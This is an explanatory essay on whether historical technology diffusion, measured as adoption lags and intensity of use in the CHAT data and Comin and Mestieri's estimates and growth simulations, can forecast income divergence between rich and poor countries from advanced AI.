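# Do historical technology diffusion lags predict international divergence from advanced AI?

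## What diffusion lags measure and why they might forecast divergence

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology across people, firms and countries after its invention. Most countries invent few of the technologies they use, so their growth depends heavily on how soon they adopt machines and methods from elsewhere and how much they then use them. Economists have traced this process over two centuries for technologies as different as steamships, tractors and personal computers. If poor countries get advanced AI (AI at or near the best that exists anywhere) late, or use it little once they have it, the income gap between them and rich countries could widen.

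That gap has widened before. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, start from Angus Maddison's figures for seventeen countries he classes as Western, including Japan. Average income per person in those countries was 1.9 times the average in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. This divergence is puzzling because railways, electricity and telephones reached almost every country over the same period. Comin and Mestieri argue that new technologies reached poor countries ever sooner after invention, but that poor countries used the newer ones less, relative to rich countries, than they had used the older ones.

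### The S-shaped curve

One of the first formal studies of diffusion dealt with corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to explain why farmers in some American states had switched to hybrid seed so much earlier and faster than farmers in others. Hybrid seed comes from crossing genetically unlike plants, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. In almost every area the share of corn acreage under hybrids followed an S-shaped path over time. It rose slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as it neared its final level. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each area:

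share adopted at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption, and a fixes the curve's position in time. The share reaches half its ceiling at t = −a/b, which is also when it grows fastest.

A later article by Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains these quantities in economic terms. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. At a speed of 1, the share climbs from 12 to 88 percent in four years, and at a speed of 0.5 the same climb takes eight. Ceilings ranged from nearly 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt to between 30 and 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and unreliable. Expected profit explained much of the variation. Seed companies went first to the areas with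 the most corn, and farmers switched faster where the same percentage gain meant more bushels per acre.

Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Southern farmers adopted late largely because nobody was yet selling them seed worth planting. A long lag in a country can likewise come from suppliers who expect little profit there as easily as from hesitant users.

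### Arrival and intensity

Griliches measured the extensive margin, which is whether potential users have adopted a technology at all. It is usually reported as a share, which leaves out how much each adopter uses the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that a company counts as an adopter whether one of its workers has the technology or all of them do. Similarly, almost none of the Iowa farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

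Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to its income and to advanced economies. It depends on both how many people or firms use the technology and how much each of them uses it. For example, the number of card transactions per person equals the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. Most country-level data contain only the product of the two factors, so estimates of intensity from such data combine them. A survey of how many adults have tried an AI chatbot measures only the share of users.

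The distinction also answers an objection from the economist David Weil, who argued that technology could not explain most of the income gap. If it did, he reasoned, India would have to be using American technology from a century earlier, yet Indian producers plainly had computers and mobile phones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) replied in *World Technology Usage Lags* that the number of computers and phones India uses also matters.

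Once intensity is counted, though, the S-curve no longer fits well. In their 2013 chapter, Comin and Mestieri report a test on 3,921 technology-country pairs in which the logistic curve described the data poorly for 53 percent of the pairs. In more than a quarter of all the pairs, the ceiling kept rising, while the formula assumes a fixed ceiling.

### Two kinds of lag

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a 2026 chapter from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), dates arrival by the first recorded use. The definition is slightly different in the formal model behind most of the estimates. There, every technology comes in successive vintages, or generations, each better than the last, and the adoption lag is the age of the best vintage in use in a country. The model holds this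 lag constant, so a country that gets a technology ten years late stays ten years behind its latest version. The two definitions could give quite different answers for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

The usage lag is the number of years since a leading country, normally the United States, used a technology as much as a given country uses it today. Comin and colleagues give the example of Uruguay, which in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Because lags are always measured in years, researchers can compare the lag for tractors with the lag for telephones, and either with the lag in income. For instance, China's income per person in 2000 matched the American level of 1894.

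A country's usage lag can grow even if its adoption lag doesn't. Suppose a country gets the telephone ten years after the United States, and its number of lines per person then levels off at the US level of 1900. Its adoption lag stays at ten years, while its usage lag grows from 70 years in 1970 to 80 years in 1980.

Something like this happened with the real telephone. Alexander Graham Bell invented it in 1876, and it took an average of 49 years to reach the countries for which Comin and Mestieri have usable estimates, so it typically arrived in the 1920s. By 1970 many poor countries had had telephones for decades, yet the average usage lag across 108 countries was still 63 years, according to Comin and colleagues. The average country was using telephones about as much as Americans had in 1907. The samples differ, so we cannot simply subtract one lag from the other, but late arrival alone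 is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that the world had some 600 million fixed telephones in the mid-1980s, three-quarters of them in the nine most industrialised countries. A commission reporting to ITU at the time found more telephones in Tokyo than in all of Africa. The poorest countries of sub-Saharan Africa often had fewer than one line per 500 people.

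The two kinds of shortfall look different on a graph. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) plots landline calls relative to total output for the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The lines look roughly like copies of a single curve, shifted right for some countries and down for others. A shift to the right means that the telephone came later, while a shift down means that the country makes fewer calls for its level of output, however long it has had the telephone.

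### The historical record and AI's place in it

Most of this evidence comes from the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn 2009) describes annual data on 104 technologies in 161 countries from about 1800 to 2003. Depending on the technology, CHAT counts pieces of equipment (such as tractors), output (such as tonnes of steel from a given type of furnace) or users (such as households with cable television). Comin and Hobijn chose country totals because surveys of individual firms and farms barely exist for most of the world.

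CHAT's coverage is uneven. Health care supplies 44 of the 104 technologies and tourism only two, and many of the series have gaps. Some series also continue into a technology's decline, so a fall in sailing ships may only mean that steamships had replaced them. For their 2017 study, Comin and Mestieri kept only the 25 technologies with data from the early years of diffusion and from both rich and poor countries. The data also end before the smartphone and long before modern AI.

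CHAT also contains few general-purpose technologies, the kind that AI most resembles. Comin and Hobijn list only three technologies in CHAT that economists commonly regard as general-purpose: electricity, computers and the internet. A general-purpose technology is used in most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these traits in the 1990s in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as their examples. Economists usually count AI as general-purpose because the same system can draft a contract, write software and answer a customer, developers keep releasing better versions, and other firms build products on top of it.

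Technologies of this kind tend to yield benefits only after complementary inputs are in place, including power, connections, skills and firms that have reorganised their work. Edison opened his first generating station in 1882. Some forty years later, in the 1920s, American manufacturing productivity growth accelerated, and the economic historian Paul David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

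One strong reason to expect AI to follow the older pattern is that countries tend to adopt new technologies in a similar order. Comin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how far countries trailed the United States in electricity in 1950 and how far they trailed it in personal computers in 2002. For electricity and the internet, the correlation was 0.81. Whatever held back the use of electricity in a country, or something closely related to it, apparently still held back computers half a century later. But these correlations only help predict which countries will be behind, not how large the gap will be or how it will affect incomes.

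### What a forecast from history would need

These data can support a forecast about AI only if the past pattern is stable enough to extend, and it is not clear that it is. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's finding of a widening gap in intensity, because latecomers can gain on early users in the years after a technology appears while the gap that remains in the long run is still larger for newer technologies than for older ones. However, WIPO extended CHAT with more recent data and found the gap in intensity narrowing for 3G, 4G and wind power.

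The forecast also assumes that AI will spread like the technologies in the historical record. Hybrid corn needed a separate breeding programme for each region, and electricity needed wires to each building, but a chatbot runs on phones and networks that people already have. Past adoption lags are a poor guide to AI if they came mainly from physical construction, though past gaps in how intensively countries used a technology may be a better guide if they came from skills, incomes or the way firms work.

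Finally, use has to affect income. Usage lags and income lags have an average correlation of 0.76 across the ten technologies that Comin and colleagues examined. But rich countries buy more of nearly everything, so some of that correlation must come from the effect of income on use. Comin and Mestieri (2010) tried to remove the effect of demand before estimating intensity. The effect on income also depends on the type of technology. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, separate production technologies, which raise output for a given cost, from consumption technologies such as vaccines and washing machines, which benefit people directly and often barely register in measured income. They found strong convergence in the use of consumption technologies, but slower and less complete convergence in production technologies. AI can be either, depending on whether someone uses it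 to run a factory or to plan a holiday.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

Predictions that AI will leave poor countries behind often combine three claims: AI will arrive there late, people and firms there will use it less, and their incomes will fall further behind as a result. The telephone shows why arrival and use need to be assessed separately. According to WIPO, people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022, so AI's arrival lag was close to zero if measured by first recorded use. If measured by the best vintage in use, the lag depends on which models people in each country can get and afford.

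How much a country uses a technology does not, in turn, determine what happens to its income. Kenny and Yang note that countries can converge in income without using every production technology equally, provided that each approaches the frontier in the goods and services it produces. A country that makes no steel, for example, does not need modern steel furnaces to converge. A technology can also spread widely and improve lives while doing little for measured income. Kenny and Yang cite estimates that a country with an income of $1,000 per person could expect 224 child deaths per thousand births in 1975 and 163 by 2005.

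"Catching up" in income can mean shortening the lag in years or narrowing the ratio between incomes. A country shortens its lag when it grows faster than the United States did at the same level of income. If it still grows more slowly than the United States does now, the ratio of US income to its own rises even as the lag shortens. Comin and colleagues found that the countries furthest behind in 1950 had, on average, shortened their income lags the most by 2000, although standard studies of growth rates had found no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones.

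## How adoption lags and intensity of use are estimated

Researchers estimate adoption lags and intensity of use from yearly totals in the CHAT dataset, such as the tonnage of steamships in use in Argentina or the number of tractors in Pakistan. They have to estimate both because no archive lists the year in which each country first used each technology or how intensively it went on to use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) showed how to infer the adoption lag from such totals, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. A 2008 draft with the same title gives the full derivation. Comin and Mestieri later added a measure of intensity and applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries.

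### The diffusion equation

The method is based on the model of successive vintages, in which a country with an adoption lag of D years can use every vintage that is at least D years old. The country's productivity with a technology such as tractors rises because the best vintage in use keeps improving and because the range of vintages in use keeps widening, which in the model raises productivity by itself.

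The gain from a wider range of vintages shrinks quickly as the range grows. Going from one year's worth of vintages to two doubles the range, while going from 50 to 51 adds 2 percent. Use of the technology therefore grows very fast just after it arrives, and then growth slows towards a steady rate. On a logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line, the curve starts steep and bends until it is nearly straight.

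With numbers in place of the two parameters that Comin and Mestieri fixed in advance, the equation is:

ln U = a + ln Y + b·t + k·[d + 0.3·ln(t − τ − D) − 0.7·ln(Y/L)] + error

- U is how much of the technology a country uses in year t, for example kilowatt-hours of electricity or the number of tractors.
- Y is the country's total output, and Y/L is its output per person.
- τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived.
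- a is a constant for each pair of country and technology. The estimate of intensity comes from it.
- b is the technology's long-run growth trend, and k sets how strongly use responds to productivity and costs. Each technology has its own b and k, but they are the same in every country.
- d stands for anything that makes a country better or worse at using all technologies at once. It changes from decade to decade.

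The 0.3 comes from studies of American firms' markups over cost, which indicate how easily one vintage can replace another. The 0.7 is labour's share of income in the United States.

Income appears in two terms. The term ln Y removes the effect of demand, assuming that 1 percent more output means 1 percent more demand for each technology. The last term has a minus sign because rich countries pay higher wages, which makes it more expensive to produce anything with the technology.

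### How curvature reveals the lag

Telling late arrival from low intensity requires many years of data, because a country with few telephones in a single year may have got them recently or may simply use few. Low intensity moves the curve of use over time down without changing its slope in any year, whereas late arrival moves the curve to the right, which changes its slope in a given year.

The average value of k for technologies measured by output is about 4.6. At that value, the term containing the lag adds annual growth of roughly 1.4 divided by the number of years since the technology arrived, which is 14 percent after ten years, 7 percent after twenty and less than 3 percent after fifty. A technology whose growth is still slowing sharply, after allowing for income and the common trend, therefore probably arrived more recently than one whose growth has already settled down.

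Comin and Hobijn illustrate this with steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American steamboat patent of 1788. The American curve was already fairly flat in the earliest data, and the estimated arrival date is 1813, a lag of 25 years. Argentina's curve was steeper in most years, with an estimated arrival in 1868, and Japan's was steeper still, with an estimated arrival in 1901. The estimate for Nigeria is 1959. Each estimate is the arrival date that best fits the later path of the country's fleet, not the date of its first recorded steamship. The data can therefore begin after the technology arrived, but they must include part of the period when the curve bends.

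An outside event can badly disturb the fit. For ships, the equation accounts for at least 95 percent of the variation in the American and Argentine series but only 14 percent in the Japanese one, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole Japanese merchant fleet.

### How the level reveals intensity

Once a country has had a technology for a long time, the lag term hardly changes any more, and the curves of different countries run roughly parallel. The vertical distance that remains between them comes from the constant a. Comin and Mestieri turn it into intensity as follows:

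ln(intensity) = (a − a_West) / k + (γ/2)·(D − D_West)

Here a_West and D_West are averages for Maddison's seventeen Western countries, and γ, set at 0.7 percent a year, is the rate at which successive vintages improve. The second part corrects for the older vintages used in countries that got a technology late. Older vintages lower a country's constant, so without the correction a long lag would also be counted as low intensity.

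These estimates suggest that Japan adopted steamships 33 years after Argentina, yet its curve reached a higher level. A single ranking of countries by "technology" would hide this.

Because of the division by k, intensity measures productivity, not the number of machines. In the model, a country whose intensity is 1 percent lower gets about 4.6 percent less output from the technology, all else being equal, so an intensity of 50 percent does not mean half as many tractors.

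### From the equation to the estimates

Each technology has its own trend b and response k, which must be known before a lag can be read from a curve. Comin and Hobijn estimated them from American data alone because they considered those data the most reliable and thought the model's assumption of well-functioning markets suited the United States best. Comin and Mestieri used data from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest series. They then held b and k fixed and estimated a and D for every country, along with one set of decade terms for Western countries and another for the rest. This second step involves estimating about 2,500 unknowns at once.

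Many of the resulting lags make no sense, so Comin and Mestieri kept an estimate only if it was statistically distinguishable from zero and did not put the technology's arrival before its invention, allowing a margin of 5 to 20 years. Of 1,841 country-technology pairs, 1,189 (65 percent) passed both tests.

Comin and Hobijn also kept about two-thirds of their estimates, and they give three reasons why the rest failed. Some series are too noisy for the bend to show. Others bend the wrong way, with growth speeding up over time, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. Others begin so long after the technology arrived that only the straight part of the curve is left. They report that adding back the imprecise estimates hardly changes their results, but they discarded only 51 estimates as imprecise and the other 394 as implausible.

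These failures are unlikely to be random. Comin and Hobijn point out that poor countries have few usable estimates for older technologies, which spread slowly, so the average lag they calculate for a poor country is probably too short.

### The size of the lags and the gaps in intensity

Comin and Hobijn put the average adoption lag at 45 years. Comin and Mestieri, who studied more technologies, put it at 42 years, with lags ranging from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. They estimate that the average intensity of use is 47 percent of the Western level. Western countries account for 306 of the 1,189 estimates in that average, so the non-Western average must be lower, although they at one point describe 47 percent as the non-Western average.

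| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity (Western level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30 |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 24 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
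| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Lags depend mostly on the technology, while intensity depends more on the country. In Comin and Hobijn's data, differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in lags, differences between countries for 18 percent, and the overlap between the two for 11 percent. In a similar calculation for intensity by Comin and Mestieri (2010), countries accounted for 43 percent and technologies for 33 percent. If this carries over to AI, the country people live in should be a better predictor of how intensively they will use AI than of how late it will arrive.

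### The two trends

To see whether the gaps had changed over time, Comin and Mestieri regressed the logarithm of each lag on the technology's year of invention, counted from 1820, and did the same for intensity. With each later year of invention, lags were 0.76 percent shorter in Western countries and 1.06 percent shorter elsewhere, and relative intensity outside the West was 0.50 percent lower.

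These small percentages add up over 160 years. According to the fitted lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags were 11 and 14 years. The gap therefore shrank from over forty years to three or four. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55 percent of the Western level to about 24 percent.

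The trend in lags is much firmer than the trend in intensity. Outside the West, the year of invention explains 41 percent of the variation in lags but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity. The reported standard error on the intensity trend is small, about a tenth of the estimated trend, but it is calculated as if the 883 estimates were independent, when they come from only 25 technologies. A few unusual technologies could therefore skew the trend considerably.

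### Usage lags as a simpler comparison

To estimate the usage lag, Comin and colleagues need a long data series for the United States but only one year of data for every other country. If a country's level of use falls between two US observations, they interpolate. The method doesn't require a model of vintages or an estimate of curvature.

The usage lag is a simple measure, but it combines late arrival, low intensity and low income in one number. The lags are large. In 1970 the average country produced as much electricity per person as the United States had 52 years earlier. In 1990 the average lag for cars was 66 years, and 70 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T Ford.

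Countries rank similarly on many technologies besides electricity, computers and the internet. Across all the technologies and years that Comin and colleagues compared, the average correlation between usage lags was 0.79. Correlations between different technologies ranged from 0.51, for tractors and air cargo, to 0.93, for telephones in 1970 and cars in 1990. Using a larger collection of about 115 technologies, Comin and colleagues also found that countries' rankings were very highly correlated. They found that countries differed about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person.

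For newer technologies the lags in years are much shorter: 18 years for personal computers in 2002, 9 for the internet and 8 for mobile phones. But a usage lag can never exceed the age of the technology, and Comin and colleagues warn that these technologies were too young for large gaps to appear, so the shorter lags do not show that the gaps had closed. Dividing each lag by the technology's age gives a fairer comparison. The average lag for personal computers was 62 percent of their age, almost the same as for cars (63 percent) and slightly more than for electricity (59 percent). The figure for the internet was somewhat lower, at 47 percent. Only mobile phones were clearly different, at 28 percent, and that figure is too low because the method assigns a lag of zero to the 32 countries where mobile phone use exceeded the American level.

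### How far the estimates can be trusted

Estimating a lag this way requires assuming that the curve bends in the same way in every country. If use slowed down in one country for some other reason, such as the end of a subsidy, the technology could appear to have arrived there more recently than it did. Comin and Mestieri concede that they cannot rule out such cases. As a check, they let k differ from country to country, and in 94 percent of cases they could not reject the hypothesis that it matched the common value. This is weak support, because tests on noisy data rarely reject any hypothesis. It is more reassuring that the lags estimated without the assumption had a correlation of over 0.9 with the original ones, and that both trends remained.

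They tested several other choices in the same way. The table gives the percentage change in lags and intensity for each year later that a technology was invented.

| Version of the estimate | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.76 | −1.06 | −0.50 |
| Curvature free to differ by country | −0.59 | −1.01 | −0.65 |
| Effect of income on demand estimated | −0.69 | −1.04 | −0.44 |
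| Separate decade terms for five income groups | −0.84 | −1.09 | −0.54 |
| Years of decline left out | −0.69 | −1.11 | −0.41 |
| Value of a wider range of vintages estimated | −0.84 | −1.12 | −0.89 |
| No correction of intensity for late arrival | not affected | not affected | −0.37 |

The income test checks whether people buy proportionally more technology as they grow richer. If they do, the original equation would count some of the effect of being poor as low intensity. In the histories of the United States, Britain and France, Comin and Mestieri found that demand rose by roughly 1.6 to 2 percent for each 1 percent of income growth. Allowing for this reduced the intensity trend only slightly.

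The last row shows the trend without a correction that the intensity formula adds, which is larger for countries with longer lags. Since those lags were shrinking, the correction shrank too, which by itself would make intensity appear to fall. Without the correction, about three-quarters of the trend remains. The direction of the trend is therefore the same under all these choices, but its size ranges from 0.37 to 0.89 percent a year.

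All of these versions use the same 25 technologies, which Comin and Mestieri assume represent everything invented in the period. They defend the choice by saying that no more comprehensive data exist. They also checked whether later technologies differed in kind, for instance by needing more capital, and found no pattern that would explain the trend, though they call this check superficial. The choice of technologies seems to affect the results. In 2010, using 15 technologies, Comin and Mestieri reported only that intensity was not converging. WIPO used a partly different sample, kept 57 percent of its estimates, and found a decline of 0.29 percent a year for technologies invented before 1990. The intensity gap therefore widened in that sample too, but at little more than half the speed.

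Relative intensity may have dropped once, around 1860, and stayed low, rather than declining steadily. The averages in the first table would fit such a drop fairly well, since the shortfall is small for spindles, ships and the telegraph, largest for cars, tractors and harvesters, and smaller again for computers and the internet. But each average covers a different set of countries, so this is only suggestive. Comin and Mestieri reply that a straight line fits better than a break. The only figures they give are for a break in 1913, which explains 2 percent of the variation, compared with 11 percent for the line. They add that their results for income hold either way.

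If intensity has been falling steadily, AI should have a larger gap than any earlier technology. If it fell only once, in the nineteenth century, history suggests that the gap for AI will be about as large as the one for electricity or computers.

Finally, intensity is a residual, the part of a country's use of a technology that remains after accounting for income, when the technology arrived and common trends. It therefore includes the effects of taxes on a particular machine, bad roads, scarce credit, a lack of trained workers and errors in the statistics. Comin and Mestieri respond that they define intensity as the combined effect of all such factors and do not try to separate them. That is reasonable for measuring the gap, but it does not explain what caused it. They acknowledge that the obvious candidates do not fit a widening gap very well, because geography has not changed and the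 quality of institutions has converged. Without knowing the cause, we cannot check whether it also applies to AI.

The lag estimates are also limited because they treat each lag as constant. Comin and Hobijn note that if the true lag changes, the estimate will mostly reflect the lag at the time the technology arrived, when the curve bends most. A country that got early computers promptly but was later slow to get the best ones would still appear to be a prompt adopter.

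### Why the method does not yet work for AI

Comin and Hobijn left out any series with ten or fewer annual observations. In November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for only four years, so they would have excluded AI in every country. Even the internet, the youngest technology in the later study, had existed for twenty years when the CHAT data ended.

To estimate a lag, researchers need to see growth slow from its early pace towards the long-run trend. For AI they have seen at most the early pace, so more data from the same early period would not solve the problem. They also need the technology's own b and k, which come from decades of data in leading countries, and no country has data on the use of modern AI going back that far.

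Suppose two countries use equal amounts of AI today, relative to income, and use is growing fast in both. One may have had the latest models since 2022 and be heading for a low long-run level of use, while the other may have got them in 2025 and be heading for a high one. Use should be growing faster in the country that got the models later, but three or four observations are too few to separate that difference from noise or from the effect of a much better model released partway through. The long-run level is even harder to estimate, because it only becomes visible once the countries' adoption curves run parallel.

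Comin and Hobijn tested their method on artificial data about the spread of computers and recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average. But they used 40 years of data, which they had generated from the same model they then used to estimate the lags.

Choosing the date of invention is another, smaller difficulty. Counting from 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models, rather than 2022 would add five years to every country's lag but leave the differences between countries unchanged.

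Researchers can already calculate a usage lag for AI if they have comparable figures for the United States and one other country. But a lag counted from ChatGPT's release cannot exceed about four years, however far behind the country is. A lag of two and a half years would look negligible next to the 66-year lag for cars, yet as a share of the technology's age it would match the average lag for personal computers in 2002.

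## How the two margins produced the historical income gap

Shorter adoption lags should help poor countries catch up in income, while lower relative intensity should hold them back. To find out which effect was larger, Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, ran it from 1765 to 2000, and compared the simulated incomes with Maddison's figures.

### What goes into the simulation

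The model has a Western and a non-Western economy. Each economy's income depends on the productivity of all the technologies it uses, and the productivity of a technology depends on how late it arrived and how intensively the economy uses it.

Before 1765, the frontier (the best technology that exists anywhere) improves just fast enough to raise incomes by 0.2 percent a year, Western Europe's growth rate between 1500 and 1800. In 1765, the year James Watt developed his steam engine, the rate jumps to 2 percent and stays there. Half of the growth comes from new technologies and half from better vintages of existing ones.

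For technologies invented between 1765 and 1983, lags and intensity follow the trends that Comin and Mestieri estimated, and both stay constant for earlier and later inventions. The two economies do not differ in any other way, so wars, colonial rule and differences in saving have no separate effect. Comin and Mestieri did not adjust the trends to fit historical incomes, so the simulated incomes could have been far from the actual ones.

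Once growth has settled down, the income gap in the model follows a simple formula:

ln(Western income / non-Western income) = g × (difference in lags, in years) + (difference in log intensity) / 0.7

Here g is the growth rate of income at the frontier. The division by 0.7 accounts for the extra equipment that a more productive economy can afford, which raises its output further.

In 1820, the estimated differences between Western countries and the others were 42.5 years in lags and 0.6 in log intensity. With g at 0.2 percent, the formula makes Western countries about 2.5 times as rich as the others, compared with 1.9 times in Maddison's data. Nearly all of the predicted gap comes from intensity, because at such slow growth a 42.5-year lag lowers a country's income by only about 8 percent. At 2 percent growth, the same lag would eventually lower it by more than half.

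### What comes out

In the simulation, Western growth stays at its pre-industrial rate until about 1830 because new technologies take decades to arrive, then reaches 2 percent by 1900. Growth outside the West takes off around 1870 and is still only 1.5 percent in 2000. The simulated income gap widens 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, while the actual gap widened 3.9-fold. Comin and Mestieri therefore conclude that technology diffusion accounts for about three-quarters of the divergence in income.

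| Average annual growth in income per person (%) | 1820–1913, simulated | 1820–1913, actual | 1913–2000, simulated | 1913–2000, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 0.80 | 1.21 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| Other countries | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Comin and Mestieri say that the model slightly underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century, but the shortfall is about a third of growth in the West and two-fifths elsewhere. The simulated income gap for 2000 is 7.4 to 1, close to the actual 7.2 to 1, but this is partly luck, since the simulated gap starts too wide and then widens too little.

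The historical figures are also uncertain. Of the 145 non-Western countries used to calculate the long-run growth rate, 106 had no income estimate for 1820, so Comin and Mestieri assigned them the median income of the countries that did.

They also ran the model for smaller groups of countries. In the model, the richest fifth of countries in 2000 were 30.7 times as rich as the poorest fifth, compared with 27.5 times in the data. Across five world regions, simulated and actual growth had a correlation of 0.99 before 1913 and 0.93 afterwards. But five regions is a very small sample, and a high correlation only means that the model gets their relative growth right. For the United States and Canada before 1913, the model produced growth of 0.73 percent a year, compared with an actual rate of 1.63 percent.

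### Separating lags from intensity

Comin and Mestieri then repeated the simulation with one or both margins fixed at their pre-industrial levels.

| Adoption lags | Intensity of use | Widening of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the estimated trend | Follows the estimated trend | 2.95-fold |
| Fixed | Fixed | 2.1-fold |
| Follow the estimated trend | Fixed | Almost none |
| Fixed | Follows the estimated trend | 3.5-fold |

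The income gap still more than doubles when both margins are held fixed. The Industrial Revolution greatly increased the income lost to existing lags, and the non-Western economy began to benefit from it about 80 years after the Western one. Incomes could therefore have diverged widely even if poor countries had never become slower to adopt technologies or begun to use them less.

If lags shrink and intensity stays fixed, relative incomes in 2000 are almost the same as in 1820. This is because, at 2 percent growth, a lag of three or four years lowers income by about 7 percent, roughly as much as the much longer lag did before the Industrial Revolution.

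Incomes do diverge for a while in this version, because lags were still long in the nineteenth century. By 1900 the gap has grown by 16 percent, compared with 32 percent in the full simulation. Comin and Mestieri therefore find that lags account for half of the nineteenth-century divergence, but this is half of the simulated divergence, which was smaller than the real one.

If lags stay fixed and intensity follows its trend, the gap widens 3.5-fold. Shorter lags thus reduced the widening to 2.95-fold, and the fall in relative intensity drove the twentieth-century divergence.

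The result therefore depends heavily on the intensity trend, which is the less certain of the two. Comin and Mestieri varied several other assumptions:

- If demand for technology rises more than proportionally with income, the gap widens 2.62-fold.
- If intensity fell once instead of steadily, the figure is 2.63.
- If all growth comes from better vintages, it is 2.50, and if all growth comes from new technologies, it is 3.29.
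- If the Industrial Revolution took a century instead of happening all at once, it is 3.1.

These results amount to 64 to 84 percent of the actual widening. But they are all based on a faster decline in intensity than the 0.29 percent a year that WIPO found for technologies invented before 1990. According to the formula, a decline of 0.50 percent a year for inventions from 1820 to 1983 eventually widens the income gap 3.2-fold, while WIPO's rate would widen it only about twofold.

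### Why incomes take so long to adjust

After the frontier speeds up, growth in the model takes about a century to move halfway to its new rate. In the standard neoclassical growth model, where countries catch up by accumulating capital, the same adjustment takes roughly a tenth as long.

One reason is that new technologies arrive late. Another is that they account for very little of the economy at first. A much better steam engine barely changes national income while most people still farm by hand. The engine's share of output grows only as its advantage over older methods accumulates, and more slowly where people use it less.

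With Comin and Mestieri's parameters, half of all output in the pre-industrial economy comes from technologies that arrived more than about 490 years earlier. Once the economy has fully adjusted to 2 percent growth, half comes from technologies that arrived more than about 50 years earlier. The adjustment takes generations because so much production has to move to newer technologies.

Although lags and intensity stop changing for technologies invented after 1983, growth rates in the two economies do not become roughly equal until about 2100. A gap in the use of a new technology can therefore affect relative incomes for decades. If incomes have not diverged within a few years of a technology's arrival, that is only weak evidence that they won't diverge later.

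### Whether low use causes low income

The simulation takes the divergence in intensity as given. Comin and Mestieri's "three-quarters" therefore measures how far incomes would diverge if intensity fell as estimated and nothing else differed, not how much richer a poor country would have become by using more tractors and telephones.

Low income may itself cause low use of technology. Comin and Mestieri account for the effect of income on demand, but not for its effects on schooling, credit and roads, so these effects appear in their estimates as low intensity.

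A common cause, such as weak courts or taxes on imported machinery, could also reduce the use of technology and slow growth in other ways. Comin and Mestieri argue that such economy-wide factors matter little, because their estimates hardly change without the decade terms that represent these factors. But those terms are the same for all non-Western countries, or in one check for a quarter of them. If a country has always been worse than the rest of its group at using every technology, the method records low intensity for each one.

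In Gregory Clark's 1987 study of cotton mills, which Comin and Mestieri cite, mills in low-wage countries had much the same machines as mills in New England but used several times as many workers per machine. Something about the mills or their surroundings, rather than a lack of machines, kept output per worker low.

### Barriers and badly suited technology

Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott argued in 1994 that poor countries put up barriers to adoption. In their model, a firm must invest to move to a better technology, and must invest more if it has to pay bribes, satisfy regulators or overcome resistance from workers and competitors. High barriers keep a country's income low but do not permanently lower its growth rate, because the growth of world knowledge reduces the investment needed to reach any given level of technology. Comin and Mestieri represent such barriers as a tax on the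 equipment for a particular technology. The tax can represent interest groups' political efforts to limit the technology's use.

If barriers are the main problem, the gap for a new technology depends on who can block it and how easily. The gap should be small for a technology that firms can use without a licence or expensive imported equipment, and lifting a barrier should lead to rapid catch-up. For barriers to explain the widening gap in intensity, however, they would have to be higher for newer technologies, even though the quality of institutions has converged.

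In a second group of theories, technologies developed in rich countries do not suit poor ones, even when nothing stops firms from adopting them. Susanto Basu and David Weil argued in 1998 that an improvement helps only workers who have about as much capital each as the workers it was made for. For example, a better combine harvester does not help a farmer who works with hand tools. Poor countries can use such improvements only after they have accumulated more capital.

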